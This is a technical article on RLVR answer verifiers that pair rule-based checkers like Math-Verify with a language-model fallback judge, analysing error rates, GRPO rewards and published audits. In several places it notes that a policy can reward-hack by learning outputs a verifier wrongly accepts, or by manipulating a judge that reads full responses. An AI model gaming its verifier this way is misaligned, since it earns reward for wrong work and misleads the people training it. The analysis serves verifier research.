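# Answer Verifiers That Combine Exact Matching with Language-Model Equivalence Checks

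## How a verifiable reward is computed, and the two-step check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, the program compares the model's final answer with the stored one, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and science. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in such programs, traces the term to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the approach. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. A program that compares answers is cheaper and needs no human annotators, and many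 researchers assumed that a model could not easily game it.

A verifier is a program that compares a model's answer with the stored one. The usual kind is a symbolic checker, a set of hand-written rules that extract, tidy up and compare answers. These rules reject some correct answers because the model wrote them in a form the rules do not cover. To catch these, a hybrid verifier adds a second step in which a language model reads each rejected answer and judges whether it is equivalent to the stored one.

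### From a problem to a reward

A training problem might be to solve x² − 5x + 6 < 0, with the interval (2, 3) stored in the dataset as the reference answer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because the policy samples its words at random. This example uses eight rollouts for the problem, the same number per problem as in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

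The policy has to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around an expression, so that a program can find it. *Learning to Correct* (2026), a paper on training models to make several attempts at a problem, describes the standard check. The program extracts the final boxed expression, normalises it by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as stray spaces, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

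In practice, some equivalence tests are more elaborate than others. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward function built on Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source library for comparing mathematical expressions. The library parses the answer into a string. If the string exactly matches the reference answer, the function accepts it; otherwise, the result depends on the library's comparison routine. This check has two stages, both based on rules rather than a language model.

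Xu and colleagues write the verifier as a function ψ(x, y, y_ref) that returns 1 if the answer y is equivalent to the reference answer y_ref *given the question x*, and 0 otherwise. They treat the question as an optional input, and many symbolic checkers don't use it, so they reject some correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle in a geometry problem, although a checker can't tell from the two strings alone that both are angles.

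Some verifiable tasks don't need an equivalence check. *Learning to Correct* also trains on mazes, where the program simulates the policy's moves and gives a reward of 1 if they reach the goal without crossing a wall, so there is no reference wording to match. The equivalence problem arises when one reference answer must represent every acceptable way of writing it.

Suppose that of eight rollouts on the inequality, one ends in the boxed interval (2, 3), another in the boxed expression 2 < x < 3, and six in wrong answers. The first two are both correct, but a checker that has no rule connecting intervals with inequalities gives a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the other seven. Xu and colleagues found that such mismatches are among the common reasons checkers reject correct answers.

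### From rewards to an update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method that DeepSeek-R1 paired with such rewards, scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. Its score, the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

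Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. The training step then raises the probability of text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage's size. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point.

With one reward among eight rollouts, the mean is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.331. The rewarded rollout gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The correct rollout that ended in 2 < x < 3 is among the seven, so the update makes it less likely, as if it had been wrong. If the checker had accepted both correct rollouts, each would have received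 about +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones about −0.58.

If the only correct rollout is the one in inequality form, the checker rejects all eight, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then gives no gradient, and the policy learns nothing from its one correct solution. The gradient is also zero when all eight earn the reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that such uniform groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes, and that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out of training. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which would change the +2.65 and −0.38 above to +0.875 and −0.125.

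If a fraction p of the group earns the reward, each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as p shrinks. A lone success on a hard problem therefore changes the policy more than one success among many. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them, that rollout also gets +2.65.

### Counting a verifier's errors

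A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. "Correct" refers only to the final answer, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning still counts.

Published error figures are easy to misread because authors divide by different totals. The invented counts below are for a checker with a recall of 86% and a precision just above 99%, close to the averages that Huang and colleagues measured for symbolic checkers on mathematics.

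| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 516 | 84 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The 84 false negatives are 14% of the correct answers, 17.5% of the rejected answers and 8.4% of all answers. Researchers use all three denominators. Huang and colleagues divide by correct answers. Xu and colleagues divide by rejected answers in their study of a dataset, and by all rollouts when they follow a training run.

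These figures are not interchangeable, because two of them change with the policy's accuracy even when the checker stays the same. If the policy improves until 900 of its 1,000 answers are correct, the same checker rejects 126 correct answers and 99 wrong ones. False negatives are still 14% of the correct answers, but they have risen from 17.5% to 56% of the rejected answers. Someone who saw only the rise from 17.5% to 56% would conclude that the checker had become much worse.

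The best-known figure in this area shows how the confusion arises. The abstract of *TinyV* reports that over 38% of model-generated responses are false negatives, but this is a share of rejected responses. According to the body of the paper, a symbolic checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses, of which about 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, or roughly a million responses, so the share of all responses would be nearer 9%. The 38.5% is also consistent with the 14% of Huang and colleagues, which is a share of correct answers. If about 82% of the answers a checker sees are correct, and it rejects 14% of those and 99% of the wrong ones, then 38.5% of the answers it rejects will be correct.

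For training, it is most useful to measure the false-negative rate over correct answers and the false-positive rate over wrong ones, because the expected reward depends on these rates. Gupta and Joshi write them as ρ⁻ and ρ⁺. A correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong answer receives ρ⁺, so the gap between them is 1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺. With the table's rates, the gap is 1 − 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.85, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. This calculation assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. It fails when the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, which is called reward hacking.

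### The hybrid verifier as an algorithm

A hybrid verifier takes the policy's final answer and the reference answer and does the following:

1. Run the symbolic checker. If it accepts, return a reward of 1 and stop.
2. Otherwise, ask the model verifier whether the two answers are equivalent, and return its verdict as the reward: 1 for yes, 0 for no.

The model verifier is a fallback that checks only the answers the rules reject, so it can change a reward from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. In the table's example, it would receive the 480 rejected answers. It could recover any of the 84 correct ones, but it could also add false positives by accepting any of the 396 wrong ones. It could not correct the 4 wrong answers that the rules had accepted.

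Huang and colleagues run the rules first because they are precise. An answer that a symbolic checker accepts is almost certainly correct, so checking it again with a model adds little. They also found that small models sometimes overthink easy cases and reject answers that a plain comparison would have accepted. Running the rules first prevents these rejections. It also saves a model call for every answer the rules accept. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for verifiers that work from a reference answer, observe that generating text to verify an answer can take about as much computation as the rollout itself.

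In the second step, the language model returns text, which must be converted to a number for the training algorithm. NVIDIA describes the usual method in its guide to NeMo Gym, an open-source library of training environments. The code fills a prompt template, sends it to the judging model, searches the reply for one of two fixed labels and maps the label to a reward. NVIDIA insists on separating the judge's failures to answer from the policy's wrong answers, so timeouts and server errors go into a separate file and are excluded from the aggregate score. In a hybrid verifier, scoring a failed call as 0 would bring back the false negatives that the fallback is meant to remove.

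### Where the design came from

Early reasoning models used one check or the other. According to Yan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 relied on rules to prevent reward hacking, while Seed1.5-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, used model-based rewards to get a more precise and robust signal. Rules leave the policy little to exploit but reject some correct answers, while a model verifier recognises more ways of writing an answer but can be fooled.

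Two papers from May 2025 run the checks in sequence, querying a language model only after rule-based code rejects an answer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer only "True" or "False" and named it TinyV. They placed it behind Prime Verifier, an arrangement they call add-on mode. They also built a version that writes out an analysis before its verdict, but did not use it in their main experiments because the longer output slowed training. Huang and colleagues placed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B behind Math-Verify and called the combination a hybrid verifier. Their second model is a general reasoning model with no special training for the task, and it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. They then tested the effect of fine-tuning the second model for verification. The differences between the two groups' language models matter a good deal for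 reward hacking.

### Documented use in 2026

NeMo Gym provides the clearest public evidence of this design in a current framework. NVIDIA's list of NeMo Gym environments includes `math_with_judge`, which covers several mathematics datasets and uses "math-verify + LLM judge" for verification. Environments for harder mathematics and for physics have similar labels, but the list does not give the order of the two checks. Pseudocode in NVIDIA's *Task Verification*, from the version 0.2 documentation, computes the verification library's verdict, calls a judge "for edge cases", and then combines the two scores. Only *ML Infrastructure*, a page on a personal website, explicitly describes the sequence as Math-Verify followed by a language-model judge as a fallback.

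How much the order matters depends on how the code combines the two checks. If it runs both every time and gives the reward when either accepts, the result is the same as a hybrid verifier's, provided that the judge would give the same verdict either way, but it takes more computation. If the code averages the two scores or requires both checks to accept, it is a different verifier with different errors. The pseudocode does not define the combining function, so it is weak evidence for a strict fallback, and the blog's description is second-hand.

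It is also unclear how much the `math_with_judge` environment has influenced released models. NVIDIA shipped training datasets for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with version 0.3.0 of NeMo Gym on 4 June 2026, and NVIDIA's technical report lists RLVR across multiple environments among the model's key technologies. These facts connect the model to NeMo Gym but do not establish that `math_with_judge` supplied the rewards.

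A similar design is used in evaluation, where the verdict counts toward a benchmark score rather than training a policy. NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)*, a page on the company's evaluation tools, describes code that skips the judge when the answers match exactly or when it cannot extract an answer. The second exception would also make sense to add to the training version, since a response with no final answer leaves nothing to compare.

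Plenty of current work still uses rules alone. *Learning to Correct* (April 2026) checks mathematics answers without a model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the comparison of extracted answers "simple but brittle" and lists the usual remedies as answer extraction, exact matching, symbolic simplification and rewards for correct formatting, but does not mention a model verifier among them.

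## The symbolic checker and the correct answers it rejects

A symbolic checker processes an answer in up to four stages. It extracts the answer from the response, normalises the string, parses the LaTeX into a mathematical expression and compares the result with the reference answer. A correct answer earns a reward only if every stage handles it correctly, and each stage can fail in different ways.

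### From a response to a verdict

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical first stage. The checker takes the last boxed expression in the response, so it ignores any intermediate result that the policy boxed.

Math-Verify lets the developer configure this stage to look for LaTeX, for plain expressions such as 3/4, or for both. For the reference answer, Cai and colleagues choose the setting that matches the dataset's format. For the policy's answer, they look for both forms. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, parsing a bare reference answer can alter the expression, so Skywork's developers wrap it in `\boxed{}` first, a step they call crucial.

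Next, a normaliser rewrites different ways of typesetting the same expression into one form. For example, `\dfrac{1}{2}` and `\frac{1}{2}` print the same fraction at different sizes, and `\left(` is a bracket that stretches to fit its contents. Some checkers then just compare the two strings.

Others then parse the LaTeX into a structured expression that a computer algebra library can manipulate. They can compare two expressions numerically, accepting them if their values differ by less than a set tolerance, or symbolically, typically by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the difference simplifies to zero. *Where the Verifier Fails*, by the independent researcher Xin (2026), includes a reference design that chains three methods: exact string match, then numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then symbolic comparison with SymPy, a Python algebra library.

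A string matcher rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3 because the strings differ, but a checker that parses both accepts it because they are the same number. Cai and colleagues use this pair to illustrate false negatives, but their own checker tests whether two fractions are equal, so it should accept 12/36. Whether an answer is "hard to verify" depends on the checker as well as the answer.

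### Three checkers and two rejected answers

Huang and colleagues compare three checkers that researchers commonly use for training. The simplest comes with verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. It relies mainly on string matching and does not process LaTeX, so it cannot take an expression's meaning into account. The Qwen-Math checker, which the Qwen team wrote to evaluate its mathematics models, processes LaTeX and can recognise more equivalent expressions. Math-Verify came later and works similarly.

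Rule-based checkers that process LaTeX still reject some correct answers, and Huang and colleagues print two examples. The first problem asks how many interior points the diagonals of a convex n-sided polygon cross at, if no three cross at the same point. Any four corners determine one crossing, so the answer is the number of ways to choose four corners from n. The reference answer is $C_n^4$, an older notation for "n choose 4". The model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same quantity written as a product, and both give 15 for a hexagon.

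Huang and colleagues describe this as a difference of mathematical formatting only, which seems to understate the problem. The LaTeX for $C_n^4$ is also what someone would type for the fourth power of a variable named $C_n$. A parser that takes it as a power gets an expression unrelated to the model's answer, and simplification will not make the two equal. The checker needs a rule for this notation and a way to tell when the rule applies.

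The second problem is to find β, given that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The reference answer is π/4, and the model wrote 45°. A checker that deletes the degree sign compares 45 with roughly 0.785 and rejects the answer. To accept it, the checker would need to keep the sign and convert degrees to radians. Deleting the sign is sensible in other cases, because it lets 45° match a reference answer stored as plain 45. A checker would have to try both treatments to get both cases right.

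### Measured recall

To measure how often such rejections happen, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets (MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1) and collected two responses per problem, 8,000 in total, from four models. Two were Qwen2.5 models that write short solutions. The other two were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that reason at length before answering.

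GPT-4o supplied the labels. Its prompt contained the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, with instructions to compare the two answers step by step without solving the problem. To validate the labels, two people independently judged 1,000 examples: 200 from each mathematics set and 200 from WebInstruct-Verified, a general-science set that includes physics and finance. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest values were 0.91, on Skywork-OR1 and the science set.

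These are good numbers, but the annotators followed the same written instructions as GPT-4o, so they tested only whether it applied them as a person would, not whether the instructions were right. Both also judged agreement with the reference answer, so both could miss a wrong reference answer in the dataset. Finally, the average comes from a random sample, which includes many easy cases, while recall depends heavily on the awkward ones, where agreement could be lower.

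Huang and colleagues then ran the three checkers on the answers from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives each checker's recall.

| Dataset | verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

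Huang and colleagues quote an average recall of 86% in their introduction, but this figure and the often-quoted 14% loss match only the column for verl, a string matcher. Averaged over the four mathematics sets, Qwen-Math reaches about 92% recall and Math-Verify 93%, so a developer who switches from verl to either one removes roughly half of the false negatives without using a language model. The difference between Qwen-Math and Math-Verify on mathematics is too small to rank them, especially since each figure is based on the answers of only one of four models.

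The three checkers do much worse on science, where even the best rejects 42% of the correct answers. Math-Verify equals or slightly beats Qwen-Math on every mathematics set but trails it by 11 points on science. Huang and colleagues attribute the low recall to the variety of the science answers, which are less structured than those in mathematics.

Rounded to two decimals, precision was at least 0.99 for every checker on every mathematics set and at least 0.98 on science. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. When the policy is usually right, few answers are wrong, so a checker can have a precision of 0.99 and still accept more than 1% of the wrong answers. On Skywork-OR1, for example, Math-Verify had an unrounded precision of 0.988 and recall of 0.877. If 800 of 1,000 answers were correct, it would accept about 702 correct answers and 8 or 9 wrong ones, which is about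 4% of the 200 wrong answers.

### Why stronger models lose more correct answers

Math-Verify's recall also varied with the model that wrote the answers. It averaged 0.92 on the two DeepSeek models and was clearly higher on the weaker Qwen models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems each model can solve. Recall counts only correct answers, and a weak model's correct answers come mostly from easy problems, where the answer is often a single number that any checker can match. A stronger model also solves problems with more complicated answers, which the checker rejects more often.

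This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the false-negative rate could rise during training as the policy improves, even with no change to the checker. But the comparison does not rule out the possibility that models that reason at length write the same answer in less conventional forms. Comparing the four models only on problems that all of them solved would separate the two explanations. With only two models of each kind, it is also hard to tell the effect of strength from the effect of reasoning style.

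### What the rejected answers contain

Xu and colleagues collected only rejected answers and checked how many were wrong. They sampled responses from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the mathematics collection Big-Math-RL-Verified, then kept those that contained a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier had rejected. Prime Verifier recognises some equivalent LaTeX expressions, so this was not a test of simple string matching.

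Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then reviewed each of the 226,000 rejected responses. Xu and colleagues counted a response as a false negative only if both models judged it correct, which gave the 38.5% figure. Of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejected response, 40,000 had at least one false negative.

Xu and colleagues read 200 of the supposed false negatives themselves and found one mistake, an answer with a missing component. The models therefore seem to have made few errors when they agreed that an answer was correct. The manual check did not cover responses that the models disagreed on or that both judged wrong. Some of these may also have been correct, so requiring agreement probably makes 38.5% an underestimate for this dataset and checker.

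The abstract of *TinyV* presents the 38% figure as a share of all responses, and other papers have repeated the confusion over denominators. Cai and colleagues give the right denominator in their text, but a figure caption presents 38% as the rate of false negatives. Xin cites "false-negative rates near 38%" and credits Cai and colleagues with the measurement. Anyone who puts 0.38 into a formula that requires a share of correct answers will greatly overstate the problem.

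Other estimates of the correct share of rejected answers are lower. In each of two training runs, Cai and colleagues sent about 8,000 rejected answers to TinyV, the small verifier that Xu and colleagues trained. It overturned 23% of the rejections in one run and 27% in the other, though those figures include any mistakes TinyV made. A rough estimate for Math-Verify comes from a baseline in Huang and colleagues' paper that accepts or rejects answers at random. Of the Math-Verify rejections that this baseline accepted, 7% to 24% were correct, depending on the dataset. Because the selection was random, this approximates the correct share of all the rejections, though the samples are small. The checkers, policies and problems all differ, so these estimates do not contradict the 38.5% figure, but they suggest that it is towards the high end.

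Xu and colleagues also sorted the false negatives into seven classes with 31 subcategories, using Grok-3-mini to label each affected problem. The largest class was language differences, where the reference answer or the response contains words as well as mathematics. Next came formatting differences, such as missing spaces or different delimiters, and then notation differences, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The mix varies with the source of the problems. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

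### Faults in the checkers themselves

Some false negatives come from parsing errors rather than difficult mathematics. Before training their models, the Skywork-OR1 developers compared five checkers: the verl version of the original MATH checker, Prime Verifier, the Qwen2.5 checker, DeepScaleR's checker and Math-Verify. They first read the parsed output for a small set of problems. The Qwen2.5 checker sometimes lost information, for example by dropping the exponent when it parsed a boxed a², and Prime Verifier occasionally stalled. The developers excluded both.

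The developers ran the remaining three checkers on responses from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, counted how many responses to each problem each checker accepted, and added their own judgment. The MATH and DeepScaleR checkers accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than Math-Verify did. Versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0 of Math-Verify differed only trivially. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* gives no error rates, so it supports the choice of Math-Verify but doesn't show how large the advantage is. The developers note that Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting and on cases it does not support, such as problems with several answers.

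Their reason for dropping the Qwen2.5 checker is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' results, in which the Qwen-Math checker performed about as well as Math-Verify. A parser that drops exponents could reject correct answers and also accept a² for a. But Huang and colleagues measured a precision that rounds to 1 for the Qwen-Math checker on all four mathematics sets. Perhaps the fault is rare, or the two groups tested different versions of the code.

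Xin looked for such faults systematically in a preprint from September 2026. The method rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as by adding a space or a full stop. Any checker that rejects the rewritten answer has made an error, so no person or language model has to judge. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some of the rewrites instead changed the meaning on purpose, to test for false positives.

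The four checkers were Math-Verify with its default LaTeX setting, Math-Verify set to look for plain expressions only, a string normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math's code, and the three-step SymPy design. The share of equivalent rewrites they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so a paper that reports only "we used Math-Verify" omits an important detail by not giving the setting.

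| Checker | Accepted, as Xin scored it | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% |
| SymPy design | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | about 42% |

The four percentages in the second column are based on different inputs, although the preprint describes the inputs as identical. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, which is a fair test of the software but makes the percentages hard to compare. The string normaliser rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, and neither category counted against it. The last column adds the exempted categories back, using the rejection rates Xin publishes, and there the string normaliser no longer leads.

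It also disappears when Xin leaves out the synthetic answers. The range then becomes 57.5% to 88.3%, with the SymPy design slightly ahead. The top two have changed places, although Xin writes that the ordering is preserved. The large gap between Math-Verify's two settings remains with or without the synthetic answers.

Whether a checker accepts an unreduced fraction such as 12/36 depends on its design and settings. Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions with its LaTeX setting and rejected all of them with its plain-expression setting. The string normaliser also rejected them all. The SymPy design returned no verdict because it failed to parse them, but it was correct on every equivalent rewrite it did judge. A developer might report such parsing failures separately in evaluation, but in training, code that turns a parsing error into a reward of 0 penalises the policy exactly as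 a rejection would.

### How much whitespace and punctuation matter

Xin found that whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of Math-Verify's errors with its LaTeX setting and 74.1% with its plain-expression setting. Both settings accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop or a line break follows. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to LaTeX parsing. Xin argues that the real problem is string cleanup, which is much easier to fix.

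The 93.0% depends heavily on how many rewrites of each kind the test included. Half of the equivalent rewrites, 15,704 of 31,266, changed only whitespace or punctuation, and Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these. It rejected rewritten sets at nearly the same rate, 37.5%, but the test included only 634 of them. If the test had included equal numbers of each kind, the rejections would have been distributed quite differently among them.

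Xin acknowledges that policies also do not produce these variants in equal proportions. For example, a full stop after a boxed answer usually falls outside the box, so a checker that extracts only the contents of the box never compares it. This may partly explain why Math-Verify accepted 93% of correct answers from a real model in Huang and colleagues' test, but only 79.9% of Xin's rewrites. Xin's claim that the audit is a lower bound on the 38% figure does not follow, because the audit measures a share of equivalent answers and the 38% is a share of rejected answers. The 46.2% rejection rate in the plain-expression setting is also higher than 38%.

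The audit is more useful as a list of things to repair than as an estimate of what happens in training. It also shows how much the results depend on format conventions that developers rarely document. In a test of only 20 answers with percent signs, Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted all of them and its plain-expression setting accepted none. The two settings split the same way on 326 examples in scientific notation.

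### A rule that accepts wrong answers

Xin also found a false positive in the SymPy design, which accepts an answer if it differs from the reference by no more than one part in 10,000. This tolerance allows for rounding in decimals, but it also applies to whole numbers. If the reference answer is 10,000, the checker accepts 10,001, which is off by exactly one part in 10,000. If the reference answer is 5,000, the checker rejects 5,001 because the relative error is twice as large.

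In Xin's tests, the SymPy design rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. It accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers overall, but that average depends on how many large reference answers the sample contains. Off-by-one errors are typical in counting problems, and the checker would accept all of them when the correct answer is large.

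The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers at every size, so the flaw is not in Math-Verify. It shows how a rule meant to avoid rejecting correct answers can also accept wrong ones. A simple fix is to compare whole numbers exactly and keep the tolerance for decimals.

### Which errors better rules could remove

Rules can easily remove most formatting errors. Deleting a trailing full stop or replacing `\dfrac` with `\frac` is safe for any question. Some mathematical conversions are also safe, because an unreduced fraction always equals its reduced form and 3 hours always equals 180 minutes. Huang and colleagues also list the hours and minutes pair as difficult for rules, but in both cases a developer only has to write the conversion. Math-Verify averages 93% recall on mathematics, compared with 86% for the verl matcher, which gives some idea of how much such rules can help.

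Extending the checker gets harder as the rules accumulate. Each new rule covers one family of expressions, and Xu and colleagues needed 31 subcategories to describe what a single checker had missed. A new rule can also conflict with the others, as the two treatments of the degree sign do.

Other errors depend on what the question asked. The string (2, 3) can be an interval or a point in the plane. A rule could treat it as an interval when the reference answer is 2 < x < 3, and could likewise interpret $C_n^4$ when the other answer is a product of four consecutive factors. But if the policy writes 45 without a degree sign and the reference answer is π/4, neither string shows that 45 is an angle. A rule that always accepted the pair would be wrong whenever the question asked for a plain number. In a multiple-choice problem, a checker needs the list of options to match "B" with the value listed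 under B.

Rules are least promising for answers in words. A developer can add synonyms to a list, but deciding whether two phrases give the same answer to a question requires reading the question. Language differences were the largest class in Xu and colleagues' audit, so answers in words probably make up a good part of the correct answers that a checker would still reject after better parsing. The published categories do not allow a more exact estimate, because notation errors include both cases that better parsing could fix and cases that it could not.

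Developers can also reduce false negatives without improving the checker, by removing the problems that cause them. Xu and colleagues observe that researchers often exclude hard-to-verify problems from training and evaluation. The Skywork-OR1 developers used Math-Verify to re-extract the answer from each written solution and kept a mathematics problem only if that answer matched the stored one. They also dropped every problem for which the checker marked all 16 test responses from the model they planned to train as wrong. This second filter removed about 21% of the mathematics problems. Most were presumably too difficult, but the filter can't distinguish those from problems whose correct answers the checker always rejects. Even after this filtering, all three of Huang and colleagues' checkers had lower recall on Skywork-OR1 than on any other mathematics set.

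## The language-model verifier that gets the rejected answers

A model verifier can match answers that rules miss, because it can read words, infer units and work through algebra. But it is less predictable than a symbolic checker. Its verdict depends on the prompt, its training and how much text it may write before giving it.

### The prompt and the verdict

Huang and colleagues use two prompts. The shorter one contains only the reference answer and the answer extracted from the rollout. It instructs the model to reply with a boxed 1 if the two are mathematically equivalent, and a boxed 0 if they aren't or if the extracted answer is nonsense, such as a random string. The longer prompt adds the original question and instructs the model to review it, compare the two answers, explain the comparison step by step and put its decision at the end.

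Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small verifier that always receives the question as well as the two answers. Its prompt describes the job as finding false negatives, which it defines as answers that are "essentially correct" but marked wrong because of minor discrepancies. TinyV replies with "True" or "False".

None of these prompts includes an instruction to solve the problem. The reference answer makes the task much easier, because a model that can't solve a competition problem may still recognize that two expressions are equal. Yan and colleagues tested judges with and without the reference answer and concluded that it is important for verification.

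The code only has to find the final label in the reply to assign a reward, but that label can vary from one call to the next. Huang and colleagues ran most of their verifiers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, but used random sampling for the models that reason at length, to prevent repetitive output. With random sampling, two rollouts that end in the same answer can receive different verdicts, and GRPO would then reinforce one and discourage the other.

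### Whether to show the question

Some answers can't be judged with certainty without the question. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question that asks whether a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is a full sentence saying that the stopped clock does. The policy answered only "stopped", which is correct.

A model can also guess the context, sometimes correctly. Huang and colleagues print the reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that compared 45° with π/4, one of the pairs the symbolic checkers got wrong. The untrained models in this test saw only the two answers. In the printed reasoning, the extracted answer appears as 45. The model identifies 45 degrees as a common angle, converts it to radians and accepts the answer. The guess was right, but it carries the same risk as a rule that always accepts the pair.

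The argument against showing the verifier the question is that it distracts small models. Huang and colleagues withheld the question from their untrained verifiers to reduce overthinking, but showed it to their trained verifiers to provide more context.

Neither choice has much experimental support. Huang and colleagues changed the prompt and the model together, so their comparison of trained and untrained verifiers can't show how much the question helped. The case for including the question still seems strong for answers in words, units and multiple choice, because the missing information isn't anywhere else in the input. A developer who worries that the question will distract the model can tell it not to solve the problem, as Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o when they used it to label their data.

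### The extracted answer or the full response

The verifier could also read the whole rollout instead of only the boxed answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called *VerifyBench*, which is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Its 3,989 questions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology at the level of university courses or academic competitions. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote one response to each question, averaging 4,553 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels.

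Li and colleagues gave every verifier the question and the reference answer, along with either the boxed answer or the full response. They capped the output at either 8 or about 4,000 tokens. With only 8 tokens, the verifiers that reason before deciding never reached a verdict.

The results do not clearly favour either input. With its output limited to 8 tokens, the largest version of xVerify, a family of fine-tuned verifiers, was right 89.1% of the time with the boxed answer and 91.0% with the full response. R1-Distill-Verifier, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, accepted 94.0% of correct answers when it saw the boxed answer and 86.4% when it saw the full response, with the longer output allowed. The comparison is slightly biased towards the full response, because the annotators saw it too and used the context to settle doubtful cases.

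Because a fallback verifier compares two final answers, the question and the extracted answer seem a better default input than the full response. The full response can help when the extraction code has mangled the answer or when the policy defined a symbol earlier. But it takes far more compute to process and contains more that could mislead the verifier. For example, Li and colleagues' annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the right result and then stated a different final answer, but a verifier that reads the derivation could easily mark it correct. The full text also gives a policy more ways to manipulate the verifier.

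### General models and trained verifiers

The simplest model verifier is a general model with a suitable prompt. It requires no training data, and a developer can replace the model whenever a better one appears. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models, which reason briefly, and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length, mostly in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Other developers fine-tune a model to verify answers. Some of these models are generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One is general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from General-Reasoner, a project to train reasoning across many subjects. The same project produced WebInstruct-Verified, the science set on which the symbolic checkers did badly.

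R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is another. Huang and colleagues built it from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns from the better part of its own output:

1. They took 1,000 problems from DeepScaleR that were not in their test set and had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write eight responses to each.
2. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer.
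3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then judged the responses as well, with eight attempts.
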